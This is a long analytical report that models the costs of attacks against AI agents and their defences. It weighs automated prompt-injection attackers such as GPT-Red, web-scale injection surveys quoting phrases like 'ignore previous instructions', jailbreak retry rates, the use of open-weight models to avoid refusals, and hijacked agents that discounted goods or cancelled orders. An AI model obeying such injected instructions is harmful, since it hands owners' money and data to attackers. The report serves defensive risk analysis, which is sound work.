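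Since Opus 4.5, the simulated revenue of Anthropic's best models had doubled every 0.7 months. At that rate, $35 million would become about $5 trillion in a year, so the trend is useless as a forecast. It also depends heavily on whether a model breaks one or two high-value contracts. The perfect score on these 12 contracts is more informative, because it means they can no longer be used to measure how much better the next model is.

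The same article gives evidence that AI can make exploits more reliable. For one flaw in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked nearly every time, using a method that two human experts had discussed and dismissed as too complex.

### Breaking into a company network for $168

An attacker can also break into the network an agent runs on and steal the agent's keys. In spring 2026, hiring a human for this work was probably still cheaper than using AI. Mythos Preview took over a small simulated company network in three of ten test runs. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester* estimates that each success cost $2,900 to $3,500, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for an expert who would need 14 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later reported that a newer version of the model succeeded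 in six of ten runs. If each run cost the same as before, the higher success rate alone would have cut the cost per success to between $1,450 and $1,750.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by December, the OpenAI model had broken into it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest cost about $50. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, despite the money spent on repeated runs.

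The conditions favoured the attacker. A setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect public use. AISI's ranges have also generally lacked defenders who notice an intruder and respond. In a real network, staff would have 15 hours to catch an attacker who needed that long inside.

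The attacker's $168 also excludes the cost of initial access, since AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained some access. Brokers on the RAMP forum asked an average of $6,400 for such access, and the buyer still had to do the rest of the work. If a model can do much of that work for a few hundred dollars, buyers can afford to pay more for the same login, which would also raise the value of an agent that holds one.

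Safeguards make the best models harder to misuse. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks that sought hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attackers could keep retrying, they would need about 12 tries per answer with Astra and between two and three with Sol. Each try also risks losing the attacker's account.

An attacker can avoid these refusals by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and no provider can switch off. In AISI's tests, such models were about seven months behind the leading ones at breaking into a network. The Decoder reports that a test run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. These are prices per run, so DeepSeek's model would be the better choice for an attacker if it succeeded more than one seventy-first as often as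 Opus and failed runs had no other downside.

### An automated attacker for AI agents

None of these figures gives the cost of a prompt injection. The most relevant system is GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the training as a contest against a varied group of defending models. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward for succeeding, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting and still finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. Sample scenarios included fraudulent payment instructions, stolen cloud passwords and switching off two-factor authentication, according to The Hacker News (2026).

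OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on a copy of the indirect-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues described. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. OpenAI doesn't report how much time or how many attempts each side had, so the result shows that automated attacks can succeed where people fail, but not that they cost less.

GPT-Red also attacked a working agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first tested attacks on a simulated agent and observed how that agent used its tools, then sent its attack to the real one. It got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. An attacker who can rehearse this way uses only computing power on failed attempts, and the owner may see only the attempt that works.

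Newer models resist GPT-Red better. Attacks that forge the model's reasoning, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on Sol. The 3.77% reported earlier for Sol was for indirect injections. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so part of the improvement may be specific to those kinds of attacks.

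OpenAI doesn't give a dollar cost for GPT-Red, saying only that training it took as much computing as some of the company's largest post-training runs. An ordinary thief couldn't afford to train a close copy, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red itself internal. But an attacker can spread the development cost over many targets. If a criminal group spent $5 million on a similar system and then hijacked 1% of a million agents, it would break even by making $500 from each hijacked agent.

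A thief could also ask an ordinary model to write injections. OpenAI tried this with GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. GPT-5.5 succeeded on fewer tasks than GPT-Red and used more tokens, but it needed no special training. The price of this cruder method is the most likely to follow Epoch AI's trend.

### When cheaper defence keeps up

Defenders can use the same tools, often before attackers do, and the strongest case for this is testing before release. GPT-5's scan cost a thief $1,738 per flaw because he had to search about 1,400 contracts to find one. A developer checking only their own contract would spend $1.22 per scan, or $122 for a hundred scans. But one scan would have prevented only $1.30 of theft on average in that sample. The case for scanning a contract is stronger the more money it will later hold.

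The developer of a popular agent can also afford far more testing than any single customer. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attackers to find and repair weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals use them. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect injections fell 18-fold. If attempts then became 13 times cheaper over a year, the break-even stake would rise to about 1.4 times its earlier level for an owner who had switched from Sol to Astra, but fall 13-fold for one who had stayed with Sol.

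Many owners can't switch that quickly. A company may need months to test and approve a new version of a model, or may run an open-weight model that nobody updates for it. The risk to an agent also grows after release, because attackers can use newer models against it. GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and OpenAI's improvements to later models don't make GPT-5.1 more robust.

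Knowing about a flaw doesn't prevent an attack if nobody can fix it. Xiao and colleagues found no way to contact the developer of one of the two flawed contracts in their scan. Four days after their agent found the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. The other contract's developers never replied, but a stranger rescued the funds and returned them to their owners. When OpenAI published its vending-machine attack, the new safeguards were still in testing.

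Contracts that pay out automatically are hard to protect because no one is there to refuse a suspicious payment. Schneier (2025) argues in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* that a human process is itself a security feature. A person who approves an agent's larger payments can stop a theft even if the developer hasn't yet repaired the model.

Companies can also give defenders a head start by restricting access to a new model, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos Preview through a programme for defenders called Project Glasswing. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, at the early end of that range, though with safeguards. Six months is long enough to repair a browser, but it may be too short for a bank that has to replace every agent built on an old model.

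Small victims benefit least from such programmes. Carlini and colleagues had already argued that AI makes it profitable to tailor attacks to many people who each have little to steal. The scan of smart contracts shows how the smallest amount worth stealing might fall. The researchers excluded about 20,700 otherwise suitable contracts that had less than $1,000 available for trading. A thief who had to spend $1,738 to find each flaw would have ignored them too. If a scan became 13 times cheaper and flaws were equally common, the thief would break even at $134 per flaw. Many of the excluded contracts would then be worth checking, although their developers may never have thought them worth defending.

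OpenAI has offered $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support to organisations that can't afford such defences, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. The money is spread over six months, starting in the United States. The offer also covers local governments, nonprofits and the maintainers of free software, but a person whose agent holds a few hundred dollars still has to rely on the vendor.

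## Checking the estimates against real attacks

If attackers' effort scales with the value an agent controls, agents with little to steal should attract low-effort, careless attacks, and agents that control a fortune should attract months of skilled work. Real attacks roughly fit that pattern, but the largest theft so far went mainly through people and laptops, with an AI tool as one step.

### Injections on the open web

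Anyone who publishes a web page can plant instructions for the agents that read it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then excluded tutorials and articles that only quoted such phrases. Of 1.2 billion addresses, 9,676 contained real injections, or about one in 124,000. Two other internet scans brought the total to 15,387 injections.

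| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting or corrupting the AI's output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, site or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Site operators planted 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, and the usual target was a program that collects web text. Few of the injections took much work, since 54 templates account for 95% of them, and the most common template tells the AI to return random numbers. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then, so many owners seem to put one up and leave it there.

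Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained 100 of these injections, and gave them each page in four formats. The models obeyed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models reading plain text and was 0.6% for closed commercial models. Obeying some injections meant only something harmless, such as switching to German, so these rates can't be used as *q* for a theft.

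Google searched several editions of the same archive. It found few attempts at data theft, and hardly any used the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Google's explanation is that attacks weren't worth the effort, because injections used to be difficult and hijacked AI systems often failed to carry out the attacker's orders. Malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and would triple in a year if they kept growing at that rate. But Google doesn't say how many it found, and a rise from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32%.

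Some web pages do contain instructions for AI agents to spend money. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes hidden text that instructs an agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Other pages contain instructions to buy running shoes for $45, donate through a payment link or subscribe to a paid plan. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds cases of financial fraud and theft of access keys.

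Such text can be profitable even if it almost never works. If the PayPal page cost $20 to write and host, and 1,000 agents with access to a PayPal account read it, the attacker would break even with a success rate of one in 250,000. The page is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable agents are.

The most elaborate page in Unit 42's collection advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount. It contained 24 injections telling an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve this one. The attacker hid them in different ways, including invisible characters, several languages and code that assembled the text only after the page loaded. An approved advertisement could bring in many buyers, so the page is weak evidence that attackers work harder when they expect to make money. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad reviewer.

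These surveys probably miss the most effective attacks. They search for stock phrases, but OpenAI reports that the most effective injections now resemble plausible requests. A site can also show its injection only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler a clean page. Common Crawl leaves out email, private documents and most social media, so it would have missed the post on X that emptied Grok's wallet.

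### Five months of work on Binance

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost $6.34 billion in October 2026. The campaign began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool he had found through a search engine (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers knew what he was responsible for and who his colleagues were.

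In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Posing as a project director at a company that did not exist, they wrote to him on a recruitment platform. They interviewed him several times, once by video with a man posing as the chief executive, and then got him to download a coding test that contained malware. Binance's security software did not detect it, and the attackers removed traces of the break-in.

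On 20 October they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's transfers. Within four minutes they had moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets.

Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that the first transfers totaled almost $400 million and set off an alert, but $1.4 billion in bitcoin left after Binance had begun to investigate. About 50 further transactions brought the total to $6.34 billion. Binance lost time because it had to invent procedures for revoking access during the theft.

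The thieves apparently never obtained the wallets' private keys. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that any had leaked. Binance's own service signed the transfers, much as a hijacked agent would.

By 3 November, Binance and other platforms had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which left the thieves with at most $3.49 billion, or 55% of what they took. Keeping it required more work, including about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, according to the tracing firm Elliptic.

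The FBI blamed the $6.3 billion Binance hack on TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied it. CBS News' *$6.3 billion Binance hack was likely work of North Korea* reported that blockchain analysts also thought North Korea was the likely thief. Binance had stopped 57 other attempts by suspected North Korean attackers in 2026, more than one a week. These attempts included fake job offers, malware disguised as developer tools, doctored browser extensions and malicious video-conferencing software.

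### What the AI tool did

The AI tool helped the attackers get from one engineer's laptop to the wallet developers. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026), quoting Binance's report, describes it as a springboard to a container deployment token, a credential for installing programs on a company's servers. The attackers didn't use the tool to get into the company or to sign the transfers.

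None of the published accounts describes a prompt injection. Someone who controls an engineer's laptop may be able to use the engineer's AI tools by giving them orders, without having to trick the model. The theft is therefore evidence about how much access companies give these tools, but not about *q*.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, lists the other steps in the attack: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he said. In his view, the new element was the victim's AI, and this is the first large incident whose public record gives reason to ask what attackers can do with a victim's own AI tools.

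He is probably right about the individual steps, since criminals used all of them before language models existed. AI could still have helped in ways investigators may be unable to detect, such as by writing the recruiter's messages. It is also unclear whether the AI tool was essential. Attackers who already controlled an engineer's laptop might have reached the same token another way, so it would be a mistake to count the whole $6.34 billion as the value of hijacking one AI tool.

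### Does effort keep pace with the stake?

Earlier in 2026, groups alleged to be North Korean stole $290 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency platform. Greig describes the theft as another sophisticated operation, involving fake companies and, allegedly, actors. The table compares it with other cases.

| Case | Amount taken or sought | Visible effort |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden PayPal instruction | $5,000 sought | A line of text |
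| Grok's wallet | About $175,000 taken | A membership token and a coded post |
| Drift | $290 million taken | Fake companies and, allegedly, actors |
| Binance | $6.34 billion taken | A five-month campaign with a fake company and staged interviews |

Effort clearly rises down the table. It probably doesn't always rise in proportion to the value, because the Binance thieves took 22 times as much as the Drift thieves with what looks like a similar kind of operation.

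Calculating the slope requires the attackers' costs, which nobody has published. One reasonable guess is that the Grok theft took one specialist a week, or about $5,000 at the earlier rate of $20,000 a month, and that the Binance campaign took ten people five months, or $1 million. The amount taken then rose 36,000-fold while effort rose 200-fold, so effort grew with the stake raised to the power of 0.5. But it is also reasonable to guess that the Grok theft took an afternoon worth $500 and the Binance campaign cost $10 million, in which case the power is 0.94 and effort grew nearly in proportion to the stake.

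Even if the cost of each attack were known exactly, a comparison of thefts would mix the effect of a larger prize with the effect of better defences. Rich targets usually have better defences, which take more effort to defeat whether or not the larger prize motivates the attacker. Binance, for example, had a security team, monitoring software and a separate signing service, while Grok's wallet acted on instructions in public posts.

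### Records of many targets

Larger datasets would help if they measured effort, but records of theft from cryptocurrency projects mostly measure *V*. In Xiao and colleagues' sample of robbed smart contracts, those with larger balances lost more, which would be true even if every theft had taken the same effort.

A better test would include the projects that nobody robbed and compare the yearly risk at different sizes. For example, if each year thieves robbed 1% of projects holding $1 million and 5% of those holding $100 million, the risk would grow in proportion to the funds held to the power of 0.35. The exponent for effort would be higher if the larger projects were harder to rob, so the test would also need to measure their defences, perhaps by the number of security audits.

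Ransom demands have the same weakness as theft totals. A gang can look up a victim's revenue after breaking in and set its demand to match. If it always asks for 1% of revenue, demands will rise in proportion to revenue even if every break-in takes one week. Ransom demands are useful for estimating the *V* of an agent with access to a company's network, but they don't show how long the gang was prepared to spend getting in.

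The price gangs pay for access is a closer measure of effort, because they pay it before they know whether the extortion will work. But the RAMP forum's averages give only one data point, and estimating a slope would require the price and the victim's revenue for each sale.

For prompt injection, the closest thing to data across targets is Khodayari and colleagues' comparison of websites by popularity. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common on those ranked between 100,000 and 1 million. Job listings, web hosting and shopping had high rates even on some popular sites, while banking and air travel had low ones. If thieves could place their text anywhere, they would prefer popular pages, which more agents read. Popular sites probably had fewer injections because of who can publish on them. Most injections came from the sites' own operators, and large companies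 control their pages more tightly. The comparison is also limited because it ranks the sites where injections appear, while the agents that read them control the money.

### When attackers take another route

An attacker compares the cost of tricking the model with the cost of every other way to get the same money. Suppose an attacker could extract $1 million by hijacking an agent, and each attempt costs $5 and succeeds 1% of the time. A successful hijack would then cost $500 on average. Deceiving the employee who approves the agent's payments would cost $20,000, so the attacker targets the agent instead.

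If the developer reduces *q* to 0.01%, hijacking the agent costs $50,000 on average, so thieves target the employee instead, which costs $20,000. Spending on attacks against the model falls from $500 to zero, while total spending on attacks against the deployment rises 40-fold. An owner who counts only injection attempts might conclude that thieves had lost interest.

The improvement to the model still helped, because the theft now costs $20,000 instead of $500. But reducing *q* further won't help until the owner also protects the employee. If staff training and a second approver raised the cost of attacking the employee to $200,000, the thief would go back to attacking the model, which costs $50,000.

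The Binance attackers changed routes in this way. After the exchange cleaned up the infection in June, they used what they had learned to reach another engineer with a different trick. The 57 stopped attempts also used various lures. Nothing indicates that the attackers first tried to trick an AI model and found it too hard, so the switch from models to people is still a prediction. People may have been the easiest target from the start.

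The attackers' route could have been cheap to close. Segal points out that a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards, is free and would have kept the coding test off the engineer's work laptop. If an agent's model is robust, a rule requiring this kind of separation may protect its owner more than another round of model training.

AI is also lowering the cost of older routes such as phishing and stolen passwords. Google reports that attackers have begun to automate their operations with AI agents. A model's *q* therefore has to be compared with the falling prices of those routes. If the route through the employee cost $2,000 instead of $20,000, the agent in the example would be safe only for stakes below $2,000, even with the better model.

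### Attacks that never become public

Almost everything known about real attackers comes from attacks that succeeded and became public. Binance disclosed that it had stopped 57 attempts while explaining a record theft. A company that had stopped as many and lost nothing would have had little reason to publish the number. Long, expensive campaigns that fail are therefore probably much more common than they seem.

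Small thefts are also less likely to become public than large ones. Some owners of agents that control little money may never notice a loss, and others may refund the customer without reporting it. Suppose thieves rob 1,000 agents of $1,000 each and ten exchanges of $100 million each. If the public learns of 1% of the small thefts and all of the large ones, it hears of ten of each. Effort would then seem far more concentrated on large targets than it is.

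Employees can have their own reasons not to report an attack. Segal notes that reporting a suspected fake interview means admitting to job hunting on a company laptop. He has no information that anyone at Binance stayed silent for this reason, but when employees do, the company learns of the attack late or not at all.

The descriptions of effort also come from people with an interest in how sophisticated the attacks appear. A robbed company looks better if the attack was brilliant, and Binance's report calls this one "a sophisticated, multi-stage campaign". The same steps sound rather ordinary in Segal's list. Unit 42 and Forcepoint belong to companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe, but their examples are specific enough to be useful.

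Researchers often have to guess attackers' motives. One page in Unit 42's collection contains instructions for agents to delete their database, an attack Unit 42 rates as critical. Google found similar commands and thought most of the authors it saw were running experiments or playing pranks. If so, their effort depends on curiosity or annoyance and won't grow with the money agents hold. Counting these pages as attempted crimes will overestimate the number of thieves and underestimate their skill.

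### Which spending model fits best

The model of repeated attempts fits the Binance campaign best. The attackers could see when an attempt had failed, and they adjusted and tried again. If the 57 stopped attempts and the successful campaign all came from one group, it succeeded once in 58 tries, a rate of 1.7%. With only one success, the true rate could be as high as about 8%. It's also unclear whether the 57 include the June infection.

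In this model the attacker spends *c*/*q*, regardless of the size of the prize. If each attempt cost $1 million, which is a guess, the total would be $58 million, or 1.7% of the $3.49 billion that was not frozen. Most of the stopped attempts probably cost far less than $1 million. A thief with the same odds would have made money on average at any cost below $60 million per attempt.

The contest model predicts far too much spending here. With only two equal rivals, it predicts that they will spend half the prize in total, or more than $1.7 billion, and the figure rises with more rivals. Unseen attackers may have spent something attacking Binance, but hardly that much. The model may still suit a public wallet that anyone can message, since attacking Binance took skills and patience that few rivals have.

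The models in which the attacker pays in advance are harder to judge because they depend on a budget that only the attackers know. If the attackers chose a budget of $1 million for a prize of $3.49 billion, the slower success curve implies a *k* of about $290. Spending *k* gives even odds of success on that curve, so a $290 attack on Binance would have worked half the time, which is absurd. The exponential curve gives a *k* of about $95,000, which is still low but more plausible. With a budget of $100 million, *k* is about $3 million on the slower curve and $19 million on the exponential one, and both are believable.

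The earlier formula for scalable attacks, *qNV* − *D*, describes mass injections better. *D* is close to zero for someone who pastes a stock phrase into a page, and most people who do this don't seem to be after money. Skilled thieves may have stayed away because too few agents had payment access to make the work worthwhile. If so, the crude injections of 2025 and early 2026 are weak evidence of what attackers will do once a million agents can pay by card.

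No incident so far shows how effort changes when a single agent controls more value and its defences stay the same. Researchers could test this with agents that have public wallets, because their balances change with the price of the tokens they hold and many of the attempts to trick them are public posts. If a token's price rose tenfold in a month, researchers could count the attempts before and after the rise, and see whether the later ones were more skilful. They would have to allow for publicity, because a rising price also makes a wallet better known.

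## Setting the robustness that each stake requires

An owner who has estimated *V* and *c* can calculate how hard to hijack the agent has to be. An attempt loses money when *qV* is less than *c*. The required robustness, which is the highest attack success rate at which attacking still doesn't pay, is therefore:

highest allowed *q* = *c*/*V*

The next table assumes two costs per attempt. The lower cost, 50 cents, is for a fully automated attempt. It buys about 50,000 input tokens and 2,500 output tokens at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An attacker with a cheaper model would pay less, which makes the requirement stricter. The higher cost, $50, is for half an hour of a specialist's time at the $100 hourly wage assumed earlier.

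| Extractable value (assumed) | Highest allowed *q* at 50 cents an attempt | Highest allowed *q* at $50 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) | 1 in 20 (5%) |
| $100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) |
| $10 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 20 million |

Current models are far from achieving most of these rates. The following table divides the same two costs by some of the lowest measured rates and one high rate to get the largest *V* that each rate protects. The Fable 5.1 rates come from Anthropic.

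| Test | Measured *q* | Largest *V* at 50 cents | Largest *V* at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, replayed Gray Swan attacks | 0.1% | $500 | $50,000 |
| Fable 5.1, computer use, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | $700 | $70,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red's indirect injections | 0.21% | $240 | $24,000 |
| Fable 5.1, coding with probes, stronger attacker | 12.8% | $4 | $390 |

None of these rates is low enough for a $1,000 stake if attempts cost 50 cents. The last column is probably too generous, because it combines a specialist's cost with the success rates of automated or recycled attacks, and a specialist should succeed more often.

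*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested a more persistent automated attack. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams shared notes and refined one another's injections, with up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. The most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was compromised in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within 320. At an assumed 50 cents a try, a full search costs $160, so with a 34% success rate each success costs at most about $470 on average. The test favoured the attacker because Google's protections outside the model were off and the agents only had to trigger harmless actions, such as logging someone's blood pressure, which a model has less reason to refuse than a theft.

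An owner should measure *q* on the agent's actual job where possible. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), attempts to get undeserved benefits from customer-service agents succeeded about 56% of the time in airline support, several times the rate in some other fields.

### Penalties and shared agents

The requirement is less strict if a failed attempt can cost the attacker more than *c*. With a chance *d* of being caught after a failure and a loss *L* if he is, the earlier condition for a profitable attack gives:

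highest allowed *q* = (*c* + *dL*)/(*V* + *dL*)

Suppose *V* is $100,000 and an attempt costs 50 cents. If the attacker also has a 10% chance of losing $1,000, the allowed *q* rises from one in 200,000 to about one in 1,000. If they can lose just a $20 account, it rises only to one in 40,000.

If one injection reaches *N* agents, the attacker pays the development cost *D* once and a delivery cost *c* for each agent. The requirement becomes:

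highest allowed *q* = (*D* + *Nc*)/(*NV*)

As *N* grows, the attacker spreads the development cost *D* over more agents, so it protects each one less. *Fake News, Real Crashes* puts the cost of reaching one more victim through a shared news feed at zero. The allowed *q* is then *D*/(*NV*), so a tenfold increase in readers cuts it tenfold.

### Why testing can cost three times the stake

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that *q* is below *c*/*V* takes 3*V*/*c* independent attempts, all of them failures. If the tester pays the attacker's price for each one:

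cost of testing = (3*V*/*c*) × *c* = 3*V*

The cost of each attempt doesn't affect the total cost of the tests. If an attacker could steal $100,000 through an agent, the tests cost $300,000, whether they consist of 600,000 attempts at 50 cents each or 6,000 at $50 each. If one attempt succeeds during the tests, the total rises to about $470,000.

This calculation assumes that the tester has no other evidence about *q*, that the attempts are as good as a real attacker's, and that attackers face no penalty. It also assumes that each deployment needs its own test. Relaxing these assumptions can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed.

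Testers don't need stolen accounts or mules, so they may pay less per attempt than a thief. If a thief's attempt costs $5, of which 50 cents is computing, and the tester pays only for the computing, the tests cost 0.3*V*. Cheaper computing doesn't reduce the total cost of testing if it also makes the thief's attempts cheaper, because the allowed *q* then falls at the same rate as the price of a test.

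A developer can also spread the cost of testing over many customers. If 10,000 firms use one agent and a thief has to rob them one by one for $1,000 each, the tests cost $3,000, or 30 cents a firm. But if a single attempt can rob all of them, *V* is $10 million and the tests cost $30 million, or $3,000 a firm.

Penalties make an even larger difference. In the example where the attacker has a 10% chance of losing $1,000, the tester needs only about 3,000 failed attempts, which cost $1,500 at 50 cents each. The tester can confirm the 10% detection rate with a few hundred attempts, but no test can confirm that the attacker has $1,000 to lose.

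Engineers can check some protections by inspecting or formally verifying code, without statistical tests. One example is ordinary software that refuses to pay any account that isn't on a list. Verifying that code doesn't cover how accounts get onto the list, so the owner has to secure that step separately.

### Choosing which quantity to change

| Defence | What it changes | Main cost to usefulness |
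|---|---|---|
| Transfer caps, delays, reversible payments | Lowers *V* | Large or urgent payments wait |
| Identity checks, fees, deposits | Raises *c* | Honest strangers pay or go elsewhere |
| Monitoring that can identify attackers | Raises *d* | False alarms and loss of privacy |
| Training and filters | Lowers *q* | Little in the best recent tests |
| Separating untrusted text from actions | Closes some routes | The agent can't do some tasks |
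| Human approval | Lowers *q* for the actions reviewed | Delay and fatigue |

A cap on *V* has the most predictable effect. Cutting *V* from $100,000 to $1,000 raises the allowed *q* 100-fold, which can be confirmed without attacking the agent. The cap has to be enforced outside the model, in software that manipulated input can't override, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. The attacker also must not be able to lift the cap, which the thief who robbed Grok's wallet apparently did with a membership token.

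A delay helps only if somebody checks the payments before they go through. If a firm catches three out of four false payments during a 24-hour hold, the thief's expected take falls by three quarters. Permissions that expire after each task also limit *V*, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that they hinder recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day, which are a main benefit of agents.

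Fees and identity checks suit agents that strangers contact directly. For an agent that reads email, the equivalent is to accept messages only from known senders, so a thief must first take over a supplier's mailbox. At i-Soon's prices that would cost at least $10,000, but a thief who can use any of a firm's hundred suppliers can probably break into one with a weak password for much less.

A monitor that blocks an injection before the agent acts lowers *q*, while one that helps police or the vendor find the attacker raises *d*. The author of hidden text on an anonymous web page has little to fear from either, so *dL* may be close to zero even if the monitor detects every injection. False alarms are also a problem because attacks are rare. If one document in 100,000 contains an injection, and the monitor flags every injection and one harmless document in 1,000, about 100 of every 101 alerts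 are false.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that in their model, neither detection nor reversal can replace prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof applies only when a reviewer can't stop the action before it takes effect. A hold can give a reviewer time to stop a payment. No such safeguard exists for a leaked file, so the agent should not have access to a file if leaking it would be intolerable.

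### Training the model and filtering its input

Training can lower *q* without making the agent noticeably less useful. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used an automated attacker to refine each training injection over 240 tries, then trained models to prefer the answer the original model gives without the injection. With 800 tries per task, an adaptive attacker hijacked the resulting version of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for the best earlier training method. Without attacks, the trained model completed 90.7% of its tasks and the original completed 89.7%.

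These results may overstate the robustness of an agent that pays invoices, because a false invoice is very similar to the real ones it handles. On another benchmark, attacks succeeded against the trained model 7.6% of the time overall, but 12.3% of the time when the injection was similar to the user's own task.

The result weakens an older argument against robust models. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) calculated when a robust model is worth its loss of accuracy. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust one must be at least 94.05% accurate. This calculation assumes that all errors do equal harm and leaves out the cost of training. They concluded that most companies should change the system around the model instead. Chen and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy, at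 least for a model that answers without reasoning first. Raff and colleagues' advice still holds for large stakes, however, because the attack success rate is still too high. A rate of 8.8% over 800 tries is about one in 9,000 per try if spread evenly, while a $10 million stake requires a rate no higher than one in 200,000, even at $50 an attempt.

Filters have a similar limit. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on older models. With no defence, 45% of attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded, and the agent completed 70% of its tasks while under attack. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, reduced the attack success rate to 12.5%, and the agent completed 75% of its tasks. CaMeL, which restricts the agent's actions, had the lowest attack success rate, at 5%, but the agent completed only 32.5% of its tasks.

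### Keeping untrusted text away from payments

CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program and runs it in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from. If the user asks for the cheapest of three quotes, the program might extract the three prices, compare them and place an order. Text in a quote can't add a step to the program, and a rule can forbid paying an account number that came from an email. But a supplier can still lie about the price, and the program will use the false figure in the comparison.

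This design works badly when the agent can't know what to do until it has read something. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on such tasks, such as following a configuration file or choosing between two actions based on a page's contents. No defence was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Defences that control the agent's actions often cost up to three times as much to run as the undefended agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that many defences do well on ordinary benchmarks because the tasks let them ignore what the agent reads.

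A simpler design rule is to deny each agent one of three things: private data, untrusted content, or a way to communicate with the outside. Practitioners call the combination of all three the "lethal trifecta". A purchasing system could use one agent to read quotes and fill in a form that accepts only a product number and a price. A second agent, which never sees the quotes, would place the order. A malicious quote could then corrupt those two fields but could not give the second agent instructions. The firm would lose some flexibility, because the form has no field for a supplier's remark that a cheaper part is available.

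### Human approval and fatigue

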